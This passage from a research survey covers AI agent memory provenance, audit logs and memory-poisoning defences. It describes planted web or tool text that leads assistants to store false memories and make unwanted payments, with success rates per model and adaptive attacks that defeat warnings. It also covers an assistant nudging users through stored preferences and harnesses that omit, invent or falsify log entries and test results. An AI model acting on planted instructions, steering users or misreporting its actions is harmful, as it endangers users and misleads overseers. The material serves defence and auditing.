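Following the graph works best when the fault occurs early in the run, as it often does in Mem0, where the extraction step tends to drop fine details. Keyword search tends to jump to the end of the run, which suits systems that fail at retrieval or in the final answer. It also used about 0.3 million tokens per failure, while following the graph used 1.9 million. Identifying only the type of error is easier, and following the graph did this in 54.4% of cases.

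All of these approaches were given the correct answer to the failed question. When the graph method also had a description of the memory system and the messages that contained the evidence, its accuracy rose from 44.2% to 58.3% on the three systems other than the long-context one. A company that investigates its own product would have the description, and the household's supplier could provide the right account number.

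Even imperfect attribution can help engineers. Deng and colleagues used it to choose which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, and after three rounds Mem0's benchmark score had risen from 59.08% to 66.70%. Rewriting prompts without attribution lowered the score to 44.73%. The experiment covers only one system and one benchmark. Attribution probably helped because engineers can pool many diagnoses, so a few wrong ones do little damage. The household has only one failure to diagnose, so a method that is wrong about half the time is poor evidence of who should pay for it.

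### Influence on the user over many sessions

All of these methods concern what the agent did. A memory can also change what the user thinks and chooses, but an investigator can't rerun the user the way they can rerun an agent.

Suppose a household's assistant stores the item "happy with the current heating-oil supplier". Whenever the household asks about fuel, the assistant mentions that supplier first. The household orders again, and the assistant stores the order as further evidence of the preference. After two years, the record contains plenty of evidence for the preference. Measuring the assistant's influence would require knowing whether the household would have compared prices or switched supplier without it, which no trace contains.

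Replaying all the conversations with the memory switched off wouldn't give the answer. The household wrote the messages in the log in response to what the assistant said at the time, and might have asked other questions if it had received different answers. A replay keeps those messages the same, even though how they would have changed is what is under investigation.

The effect in any one session may also be too small to detect. Suppose each conversation reduces the household's chance of comparing prices by 3% of its current value. After 20 conversations, the chance is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%, of its original value.

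Some short tests can reveal unnecessary personalisation before it has affected months of interactions. *ConMem* (2026) describes testing a memory before storing it by comparing the agent's responses with and without it on three kinds of request. For the memory "prefers not to be asked about routine payments", these might be a request to pay the electricity bill, a request for a recipe, and an invoice with new bank details. The memory should help with the first, make no difference to the second, and not stop the agent from asking about the third. This test measures the agent's responses but not the user's reaction to them.

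*Remembering More, Risking More* has the same limitation, since its comparison with a memory-free agent shows whether a response became unsafe, not whether the user's choices narrowed. The sycophancy tests in *PersistBench* also score the assistant's answers, not their effect on the user. Those scores are an unreliable measure of that effect, because an assistant can flatter a user for months without changing the user's mind, and answers that each seem balanced can still change it.

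A direct measurement would need a comparison group. A company could randomly assign consenting users to an assistant with or without memory for several months, then have both groups make the same kind of choice outside the assistant, such as picking a fuel tariff from a complete list. Withholding memories at random within one person's sessions, as Behnam and Wang do with test questions, would work less well, because what the user learned in earlier sessions carries over into later ones. Comparing memory on with memory off would measure only the effect of memory, so measuring the influence of the assistant as a whole would require some users to go without the assistant.

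Such a trial would estimate an average effect. If 45% of users without memory compared prices and 30% of those with it did, memory would have reduced the share who compared prices by 15 percentage points. Nobody could tell from those figures whether a particular household would have found a cheaper supplier without memory.

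## Keeping the record trustworthy

Lineage searches, rollbacks and replays are only as reliable as the record they start from. The company that runs the household's assistant holds the log of the misdirected payment and may have to pay for the loss. It could delete the entry showing that its consolidation step dropped the web address, or its software might never have written that entry.

The harness, the program that runs an agent's loop, usually also writes the agent's log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) compared the logs of five harnesses with an independent record of the same runs. One of them, the coding harness SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection. Such rejections left gaps in the logs of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Nobody had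 tampered with these logs, and nothing in them showed that anything was missing.

Careful reading doesn't reliably detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one place in each of 115 logs and asked models and people whether each log was genuine. The best model at telling them apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A human panel, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

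### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle logs

A cryptographic hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the assistant signs a memory item, a valid signature shows that somebody with the assistant's private key signed exactly that text. MemLineage, a defence against poisoned memories, signs its record of how memories derive from one another.

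The operator could still remove a signed entry. A hash chain makes this detectable by computing each entry's hash from the previous hash and the entry's content, hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the content and ‖ joins two strings. If someone changes or removes an entry, the later hashes no longer match.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without reading the rest. Suppose the household's log has four entries.

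| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | The assistant stores the account number from the web page | a = H(e₁) |
| e₂ | The consolidation step writes the summary | b = H(e₂) |
| e₃ | The planning agent retrieves the summary | c = H(e₃) |
| e₄ | The payment agent sends the money | d = H(e₄) |

The operator hashes these in pairs, p = H(a ‖ b) and q = H(c ‖ d), and then hashes the results to get the root, R = H(p ‖ q). On the day of the payment, it gives R to an outside party, such as a timestamping service. Months later, the household's lawyer asks for proof that the log contained e₂. The operator supplies e₂, a and q, and the lawyer does three calculations.

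1. Hash the entry to get b = H(e₂).
2. Combine it with the supplied a to get p = H(a ‖ b).
3. Combine that with the supplied q to get H(p ‖ q), and compare the result with R.

If the two match, the log contained exactly this entry when the operator handed over R. The lawyer never sees the other three entries, which could concern other customers. Such an inclusion proof stays short as the log grows, and for a million entries it needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs covering billions of website security certificates, works this way. *Right to History* (2026) proposes the same structure for agents' actions.

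The protection depends on someone other than the operator holding R. An operator with the only copy of R could rewrite the whole log and compute a new chain, new signatures and a new root. The design in *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to an outside store, which is called anchoring.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) measured what each layer adds by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A hash chain alone exposed the changes at nine positions but missed those to the final entry, because no entry follows it. Merkle trees over batches of 100 entries exposed the changes at all ten. Only comparing the logs with roots published on a blockchain exposed a fork, in which the operator keeps two consistent histories and shows them to different people.

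The full system added about 48 microseconds per action, and the team estimates that anchoring 100,000 actions on a low-cost network would cost $2.30. An intruder can still rewrite any records the operator has not yet anchored, which could cover up to 100 seconds of history for an agent that takes one action per second.

### Why a valid log can still be incomplete

These methods show who signed an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true, so a tamper-evident log would have preserved the wrong account number.

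Signatures and hashes can't show that a log contains everything that happened, as Zhao and colleagues prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026). Suppose the operator claims that a person approved every payment in November. The agent might have made two approved payments and logged both. Or it might also have made a third payment without approval and without logging it. The log, signatures and hashes would be identical in both cases. No rule based only on the log can distinguish them, so a sound rule has to leave the claim undecided. Refuting the claim is easier because one unapproved payment is enough if a complete record of approvals exists.

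Dai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving the coding harness Aider a hash chain over its own log. They then made Aider omit the model's reply from the log in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and the chain still verified in all 28 runs.

Their remedy is a second record, written by software that the harness doesn't control. Every harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so the second recorder logs the traffic with the model, the processes that start and the files that change. A program then compares this record with the harness's log, treating events missing from the log as omissions and entries found only in the log as inventions or rewrites. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though in 15 of them it found the calls that SWE-agent had failed to log.

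Both recording points are necessary. In another test, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the log received the result. The record of model traffic therefore contained the same false result, but the record of processes exposed it in all 11 runs where the software test had failed. The coding tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results don't cover memories carried through weeks of sessions.

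In the household's case, the bank keeps an independent record of the transfer. If the operator rents its model from another company, that company may also have copies of the model calls. Its copy of the consolidation call would be especially useful because it contains the thirteen original items and the resulting summary. Dai and colleagues retrieved one provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their own record exactly. But when one company both supplies the model and runs the assistant, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, its copies aren't independent. A second record also duplicates personal data, so Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields needed to settle the claim.

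### Audit-trail proposals and what is in use

Several recent designs combine these parts. Agent Flight Recorder logs each action's intent, policy checks, human approval, execution and effects, along with the sources, code and delegation behind it. *Mandato* (2026) links every decision to the mandate that allowed it. It also includes a plan to seal batches of entries with qualified timestamps, which carry a legal presumption of integrity in the EU. *Proof of Execution* (2026) puts the authorisation, the effects and the context for a replay into one record.

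The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft that requires tamper-evident audit records for agents. Zhao and colleagues point out that the draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. A log with only those fields would show that the household's assistant made a payment, but not to which account.

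Attested execution makes it harder for an operator to alter the recording software. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. As *AI Identity* (2026) explains, it can give a remote verifier cryptographic proof that specific, unmodified code is running. If every payment had to pass through a gateway in such an environment, the operator couldn't secretly turn off logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this design to future work. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for supercomputers that monitors agents from within the operating system. By default, it signs a summary of their file access and network activity every second.

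Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is trustworthy. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that a verifier who can't inspect a proprietary program learns only that something ran correctly. The checking software can also have faults. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports one in the freshness check, which is meant to stop anyone from presenting an old attestation as new. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but according to *Agent-OSI* (2026), producing one for a neural network takes orders of magnitude more time and memory than the computation itself.

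Systems in use do much less than this. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen kept nothing comparable. A language model made these judgements from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. Cloud services offer more. Amazon's CloudTrail issues digests that reveal later changes to its logs, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that customers still have to trust Amazon. They add that the EU's upcoming logging rules for high-risk AI systems don't prescribe cryptographic tamper evidence.

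### Erasing data from a log that must not change

An unalterable log preserves evidence against the operator, but it also preserves personal data that a user may have a right to erase. Ding and colleagues conclude that fulfilling an erasure request would require breaking a ledger's rule against revisions.

In July, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). According to El Derecho's *El Comité Europeo de Protección de Datos aprueba las Directrices* (2026), the right to erasure applies in full. The Board advises operators to keep personal data off the blockchain and record only keyed hashes or similar commitments on it. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, adds that the Board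 doesn't accept the technology as an excuse for non-compliance. The same reasoning would presumably apply to other logs that an operator has promised never to alter.

The simplest technique is a deletion marker, a new entry that flags an old one for software to ignore. This keeps the history intact but doesn't erase the data. Deleting a memory can even create a new copy of it. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0's open-source software writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Records of erasure requests can also contain too much information. Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for this in 2022, according to *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026).

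Alternatively, the operator can store only a hash of each entry in the log and keep the content in an ordinary database. After the operator deletes the content, the chain still verifies, and the leftover hash becomes what *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) calls a dangling pointer. But a plain hash of a short text is easy to reverse. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a laptop could hash them all within minutes to see which one matches. A keyed hash prevents this guessing as long as the key stays secret. The log may still keep times and tool names that help identify someone. Once every copy of the content is gone, the hash proves only that an entry existed.

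A third technique is to encrypt each entry and destroy its key on request, which makes every copy unreadable, including those in old backups. This works only if nobody can recreate the key. In Agent Flight Recorder, the software derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, so destroying the entry's key doesn't make the entry unreadable while the batch key exists.

Destroying an entry's separate key also doesn't erase what a model derived from that entry. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in long conversations and had a model write memories from them. They then erased the original messages and gave an attacker all the files and current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion. Destroying a separate key for each message only reduced this to 67, because the model had copied the secrets into its own summaries and facts.

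The Linera system computes each memory's key from the keys of all the inputs the model had when it wrote that memory. Destroying one message's key therefore makes every memory descended from that message unreadable, without anyone having to find those memories. The attacker recovered none of the secrets.

But Linera also erases memories that contain nothing from the forgotten message. If a user forgets a random share p of messages, a memory linked to f messages survives with probability of about (1 − p)ᶠ. When the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, each memory was linked to about 180 messages, and forgetting 1% of messages erased 73% of the memories. When the model saw only four messages at a time, 3.8% were erased. Rewriting the lost memories from the surviving messages restored the quality of the agent's answers. For the household, forgetting the web page would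 make the whole payment summary unreadable until the assistant rebuilt it from the other twelve items.

Linera leaves the links between memories readable, along with their sizes and creation times. It also can't reach copies that left the system before the request. No technique can both erase a fact and keep it as evidence, so the household might have destroyed its proof of where the number came from if it had erased the page's content before noticing the missing money.

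### Recovering the author from the text

Logs can also be missing, for example when someone copies the final report from a team of agents into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), which puts a statistical mark for each agent into the text itself.

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. IET gives each agent a secret key that raises some scores slightly and lowers others. The affected tokens change with the preceding text, so a reader sees no pattern.

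The auditor has a registry of all the agents' keys. For the token at position j and each agent a, the auditor calculates xⱼ(a), which is higher if that agent's key favoured the token. One token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages over a window of 64:

f(t, a) = (xₜ(a) + … + xₜ₊₆₃(a)) / 64

The average score stays near zero for agents that didn't write the passage and rises for the one that did. The auditor splits the text where the leading agent's margin shifts and assigns each segment to the agent that scores highest in it.

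Nian and colleagues tested IET on conversations among four to six agents running on Llama-3.1-8B. It assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, achieved 74–84%, and language models that only read the text stayed below 33%. IET had no significant effect on scores on two math tests. On a benchmark of failed tasks, removing the agents' names reduced one method's success at identifying the responsible agent from 54% to 4%. IET raised it only to 24%.

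Rewriting weakens the mark. Translating the text into French and back lowered accuracy by 2.4%, and going through Chinese lowered it by 5.3%. Replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text lowered it by 5.6%. The auditor already knew the segment boundaries in these tests, so losses in practice could be larger. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier paraphrasing weakens the mark further, and they didn't test deliberate removal or forgery.

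Every agent has to take part, because the method as described always attributes text to a registered agent, even when an unmarked agent wrote it. The mark is added while the model chooses tokens, so a company renting a model online would need the provider's help. The registry also needs protection, because anyone with an agent's key could write text that carries that agent's mark.

IET would not help the household much. A one-line payment instruction is much shorter than the 64-token window. A mark also identifies the agent that wrote a passage, not the source of its content, so an account number copied from the summary would count as the planning agent's text.

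### Hiding a mark in memory updates

*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) puts the mark in the memory store, so that an owner can identify a leaked or migrated copy without its logs. When an agent saves something, it often has several equally good options. It could store "likes oat milk" or "prefers oat milk", update either of two notes, or link a new note to either of two others.

MemMark has the model list four candidates and give each a weight, then uses a secret key to choose among them. In the simplest case, two wordings have equal weights. The key and the context determine which stands for 0 and which for 1, and MemMark stores the wording that matches a bit of a 40-bit identifier. Over many choices, each candidate appears about as often as its weight implies, so the mark isn't visible without the key.

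MemMark attaches a "sidecar" to each memory item containing the data needed to repeat the choice. It also builds a Merkle tree of each session's choices and signs the root. A verifier with the key repeats the choices and reads off the bits.

In tests on ten long conversations, the verifier recovered all 40 bits from the final snapshot. With the wrong key, it recovered 15%. When the verifier relied on an external log that was half missing, recovery fell to 51%. Across three models and two memory systems, the average question-answering score hardly changed, going from 28.2 to 28.0. It rose from 31.4 to 32.6 on A-MEM but fell from 24.9 to 23.5 on Graphiti.

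Recovery from a snapshot works only if the snapshot still contains the sidecars and the signed root, so a thief who copied only the text of the memories would leave nothing to verify. Zhang and colleagues also tested nine kinds of tampering. At the highest strength, edits to the saved records reduced recovery on A-MEM to 47% on average. Deletions left the surviving records fully readable, and the verifier could detect that others were missing.

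The attack that Zhang and colleagues call a paraphrase adds a marker to the saved context without rewording any memory. Their results therefore don't show whether the mark would survive a consolidation step that rewrites many items into one, and they leave periodic summarisation to future work.

The verifier needs the same secret key that was used to make the choices, so anyone who can check them could also imitate them. The household would have to trust the operator's own check or find an independent party to hold the key. Even a valid mark would not show that a memory is true. The household's assistant stored the wrong account number itself, so MemMark would have authenticated it.

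## Stopping untrusted memories from authorising actions

In memory poisoning, an outsider puts text where an assistant will read it, such as a web page, email or shared document, and the assistant stores it as if it were a fact about the user or an instruction from them. A signature check would pass this memory because the assistant wrote it itself. The harm comes in a later session. The household's wrong account number may have been a typing error, but an attack would work the same way.

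### How often assistants store and use planted text

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) separately measured whether an assistant stores a false memory after reading a document, whether a later session retrieves it, and whether the assistant then acts on it. Each of the 700 test cases pairs a realistic document, such as a news article or a legal filing, with a false memory. 500 of the false memories, such as an invented favourite brand, are meant to change what the assistant says, and the other 200 are meant to change what it does with its tools.

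When assistants managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the memories about answers and 91.5% of those about tool use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of the memories about answers but only 6.5% of those about tool use.

The table gives percentages for false memories at all three stages when the later task was related to the memory. The first four columns of figures cover 100 tool-use cases per model, and the last covers 100 cases about answers.

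| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | All three stages | All three stages, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 63 | 41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 98.7 | 83.3 | 65 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 60 | 73.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83 | 97.6 | 81.5 | 66 | 69 |

For GPT-5.5, the end-to-end rate is 0.79 × 0.987 × 0.833 ≈ 0.65. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only three of the 100 tool-use memories, but it acted on all three. In a larger test, the researchers put the false memories directly into the store, and Sonnet acted on 60% of them in related tasks. Sonnet is therefore protected mostly because it rarely stores such memories, and it is much more vulnerable to any that enter the store another way.

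That 60% is the bottom of a range, 60–89%, which the results table shows is how often models acted on a memory already in their context in related tool-use tasks. The paper's introduction presents this range as a retrieval rate, but retrieval itself was 94–98%. In unrelated tasks, the end-to-end rate was at most 5% when a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, so a planted memory can sit unnoticed until a relevant request arrives.

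Some products leave storage to a separate memory manager. In this arrangement, the manager received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document. It still stored 75% of the false memories about answers when GPT-5.5 was the assistant, because the reply repeated the planted content. A manager like this can't label the document as the source because it has no record that a document was involved.

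The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 of them worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that the problem extends to real products, but not how common it is.

Instructions to the model are an unreliable defence. Even after a plain warning not to take memories from documents, GPT-5.5 stored 94.6% of the memories about answers. An optimised warning cut this to 1.2%, but adapting the attack to the warning raised the rate to 15.2%. For Kimi K2.6, the same adaptation raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%.

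### How planted text spreads through a memory store

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, follows a single piece of planted text through many later sessions. The researchers gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna sequences of ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with the planted text in one tool result in the first session. The table shows the results, in per cent, for five memory systems over 93 sequences. "Tuned" means the researchers adapted the text to the memory system.

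| Memory system | Stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed it | Same, with tuned text | Retrievals that included a later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 | 39.7 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 18.2 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 | 22.7 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 | 21.9 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 | 37.7 |

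The last column matters most for provenance. When an agent retrieves planted text and acts on it, its record of that session can go back into memory as a new entry. An operator who deletes only the original leaves these copies in place. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies may also make the instruction look like an established requirement.

The effect weakens as the memory store fills. After about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, agents obeyed the planted text in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But a single misdirected payment is enough to cause a loss, and with Memora, 45% of the sequences still contained at least one task in which the agent obeyed the planted text.

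### Labels and taint tracking

Because models often fail to distinguish planted text from the user's own facts, some researchers enforce the distinction in ordinary software. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before a sensitive action. Taint tracking carries a label such as "untrusted" from a source to any data derived from it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in a system called Fides. Each item has an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and anything made from both kinds is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U). A more detailed label lists everyone who could have contributed. The label on text that combines the household's message with the web page would then list both the household and the page's publisher.

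Under the basic policy, the agent may take a consequential action only if the decision to act and all its details are trusted. A finer-grained policy can require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text in the message. If the household's assistant had read the page and tried to pay in the same session, either policy would have blocked the payment.

Nobody can see exactly which inputs shaped a model's output, so Fides gives the output the combined label of everything in the model's context. A paraphrase of an untrusted web page therefore stays untrusted. But one such page can also make all later work in the session untrusted. To limit this, Fides keeps untrusted results in variables that the planning model can pass on without reading. A separate model with no tools can answer a restricted question about a variable, and a yes-or-no answer lets through only one bit of untrusted influence.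 With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, and with GPT-4o it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same kind of enforcement.

But Fides's labels last for only one run, so they would have been gone before the household's payment. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a partial fix for agents that work through a command line, which is to keep labels on files from one session to the next.

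An auditor will struggle to recover a lost label afterwards. Conventional taint tracking follows a value as a program copies it from one location in the computer's memory to another, but a language model generates new text rather than copying its input in this way. If it turns "send payments to the new account" into "the supplier has changed banks", a search for matching words won't link the two.

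*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which looks for other evidence connecting untrusted sources to actions. Although Wang and colleagues' survey groups it with Fides, NeuroTaint does save its labels with stored memories and restore them in later sessions. After a sensitive action, it compares the action's details with each untrusted source that could have reached it, first for exact or partial overlap and then for similar meaning. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the action without that source, but it doesn't rerun the agent to check.

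The team tested both systems on its own benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, while Fides found 108 and raised 106. The comparison disadvantages Fides, which is designed to block risky paths, not to judge whether content flowed along them. Fides also flagged nothing on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which may reflect how the team connected it. NeuroTaint missed the most flows, three of ten, on Mem0, the framework in the benchmark's cross-session memory example. Because NeuroTaint works after the event, it could have helped the household find other misdirected payments but not prevent the first one.

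### MemLineage: a signed family tree for each memory

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) aims to keep the label when a memory is paraphrased and after the session ends, and to check it before the agent acts. Every memory is a signed entry that lists the entries it was derived from. The household's summary might look like this:

| Field | What it holds | The household's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier, time and random number | Details that make the entry unique | Written on the night of the consolidation |
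| Content | The text of the memory | Payment preferences, including the account number |
| Writer | The user, agent, tool or outside source that wrote it | The assistant |
| Source hash | A fingerprint of the original data | Fingerprint of the thirteen items |
| Context hash | A fingerprint of the prompt at the time of writing | Fingerprint of the consolidation prompt |
| Trust level | 0 trusted, 1 derived from trusted, 2 derived from untrusted, 3 external | 3 |
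| Parents | The entries in the model's context at the time | The thirteen items |
| Weights | A score from 0 to 1 for each parent's influence | Thirteen scores |
| Signature | A signature over all the other fields | Made with the assistant's key |

The signature and a Merkle log of the entries expose later changes and deletions. Neither would help if the assistant itself had signed the summary as trusted, so the summary's trust level has to come from the entries it was made from.

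The parents and weights form a graph. Let w(p, c) be the influence of parent p on entry c, and let τ be a threshold that the operator chooses. An entry takes the worst trust level among the parents whose weight exceeds the threshold:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }

If no parent exceeds the threshold, trust(c) = 0, which means that the entry counts as trusted.

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label persists along any chain of strong links. If entries p₀, p₁, …, pₖ each derive from the one before, every link has a weight above τ, and trust(p₀) ≥ 2, then trust(pₖ) ≥ 2.

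The proof is by induction on the number of links. With no links, pₖ is p₀ and the claim is true by assumption. Otherwise, suppose trust(pₖ₋₁) ≥ 2. The link from pₖ₋₁ to pₖ is above the threshold, so pₖ₋₁ is one of the parents included in the maximum, which is therefore at least 2.

The proof doesn't depend on how the entries are worded, so a paraphrase can remove the label only by lowering a weight.

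### What the gate would do with the household's payment

Two simple ways to set the weights are to give every parent a weight of 1 or to have a second language model score each parent's influence. If every parent has a weight of 1, all thirteen items count as parents of the summary. The item from the web page has trust level 3, so the summary also gets level 3 and keeps it for three weeks.

When an agent retrieves a memory, the software verifies the memory's signature and adds a trust-level tag beside it in the prompt. Before a sensitive action, a gate reads these tags directly instead of relying on the model's account of what it used. The gate takes the lowest trust level among the memories referenced in the action's details, then checks each important detail against a list of sources allowed to supply it. For a payment, the recipient might have to come from a trusted bill or a new request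 by the user.

The gate can allow the action, refuse it, prompt the user, remove the untrusted memory and let the agent try again, or replace the untrusted detail with one from an authorised source. The household's payment takes its recipient from a level-3 summary, so the gate wouldn't allow it unchanged. If the invoice came from a billing system that the operator trusts, the gate could substitute the invoice's account number and let the payment proceed. If the invoice came by ordinary email, it would be an external source too, so the gate would have to refuse the payment or prompt the user. That would also protect the household if the fraudster had doctored the invoice.

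In the household's team of agents, the payment agent receives only the planning agent's instruction, not the summary, so the tag on the summary wouldn't be in its prompt. The operator would have to record the instruction as an entry with the summary as its parent, or check the recipient before the planning agent sends the instruction.

Treating all parents alike also makes the gate flag harmless payments. The same summary might contain the electricity company's account number, which the household typed in itself. Because one of the thirteen parents is a web page, the gate would flag a payment to that account too. Again, separate entries would avoid this.

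### Choosing the threshold

A second model's scores could narrow the label to the parents that mattered, but then the threshold becomes critical. To explore this, Ouyang and Hou assume a judge whose scores fall with each rewrite, so that the kth link has weight

wₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

The untrusted label survives k rewrites only if every weight up to wₖ is above τ. The weights keep falling, so it is enough to check that wₖ is above τ.

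| Rewrites | Weight of the last link | τ = 0.10 | τ = 0.30 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 2 | 0.630 | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| 3 | 0.441 | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| 4 | 0.309 | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| 5 | 0.216 | Survives | Lost | Lost |

A higher threshold gives weaker protection because more parents fall below it and are ignored. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.30 for up to three rewrites and at most 0.10 for up to five. The arithmetic allows any threshold below 0.441 in the first case and below 0.216 in the second. The recommended values are lower because Ouyang and Hou tested only a few widely spaced thresholds, but these values also leave a useful margin.

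Even a threshold of 0.10 would fail at the eighth rewrite, when the weight is about 0.074. If the household's assistant rewrote its summary every night, the label would disappear on the eighth night, and by the twentieth the weight would be about 0.001. Once a link falls below the threshold, the new entry counts as trusted, and so does everything later derived only from it.

A formula produced these scores. A real judge compares each entry with its immediate parent, so its scores needn't fall with distance from the web page. If each night's summary repeats the account number and most of the previous night's text, every link could score highly. The first consolidation is a bigger danger for the household, because the page supplied just one number in a summary of thirteen items. A judge that scores overall influence might give the page 0.2, even though that number determines where the money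 goes. In one of the tests, the harmful action went through when an untrusted parent had a weight of 0.2 and the threshold was 0.3.

### How much the zero attack rates show

The main test compares no defence, signatures alone and MemLineage against three kinds of attack. The first plants entries with no valid signature, the second gets a harmful entry stored under the agent's own signature, and the third leads the agent to write a harmful entry itself while summarising outside text. All three attacks succeed when there is no defence, signatures alone stop only the first, and MemLineage stops all three.

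These results come from a scripted test with no live model. The attacks follow fixed steps, the simulated agent is always fooled, and every parent has a weight of 1. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that the label reaches the final entry if the software has recorded the parents. The test therefore confirms that the program implements the design, but the rate of zero doesn't estimate how often real attacks would fail.

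Tests with live models are small. In one, a model summarised an outside document into memory and retrieved only the summary in the next session. GPT-5.3-Codex took the unwanted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. With so few trials, the true rate under MemLineage could be as high as 16%.

In another test, on six pairs of banking tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, a deliberately gullible agent carried out every attack without a defence and none with MemLineage. AgentDojo has no memory between sessions, so this tested the gate but not how labels pass from one memory to the next. The trusted bill details also came from the benchmark's own answers, whereas a real operator would need a source such as a bank's invoice records.

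The design's main weakness is that it treats an entry with no strong parent as trusted. An attack can succeed if the software fails to record the untrusted parent, if other parents dilute its score, or if planted text causes the judge to give that parent a low score. An outage could also make an untrusted memory count as trusted, because the software assigns a low weight when the judge times out, and the rule ignores parents whose weight is below the threshold. Ouyang and Hou nevertheless describe the low weight as the safe outcome.

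They acknowledge most of this risk and propose several defences. The judge receives the text it scores as quoted data and is instructed to ignore any commands inside it. Operators can also treat entries without a strong parent as untrusted by default, or require several scoring methods to agree. A stricter mode refuses any sensitive action based on a memory with no recorded parent, counts every untrusted parent with a positive weight, and lowers the threshold for memories that have been summarised several times. In scripted tests, these measures blocked the attacks that had got past the default settings. The measures can't recover a parent that the software never recorded, so they treat its absence as suspicious.

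### The cost in false alarms

The stricter mode also treats some legitimate memories as suspect. If the household types in its supplier's account number and asks the assistant to remember it, the new entry may have no parent. The stricter mode would then block payments based on that entry until the household confirmed it again or the operator linked it to a trusted source. Ouyang and Hou analysed four legitimate uses of memory, and the stricter mode blocked only this one.

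With the default settings, MemLineage allowed all four. But two of them involved no sensitive action, and the scripted test couldn't show how often a real judge would wrongly connect a harmless memory to an untrusted source. The researchers leave that measurement to later work.

They also tested 13 legitimate actions in which trusted and untrusted information appeared together. A rule that refused whenever anything untrusted was in the context blocked all 13. Checking each detail separately allowed 9 to proceed, some after the attacker's value was replaced, and still kept out every value the attacker supplied. In the test with the gullible agent, the agent completed two of the six original tasks under outright refusal and four when unauthorised details were replaced.

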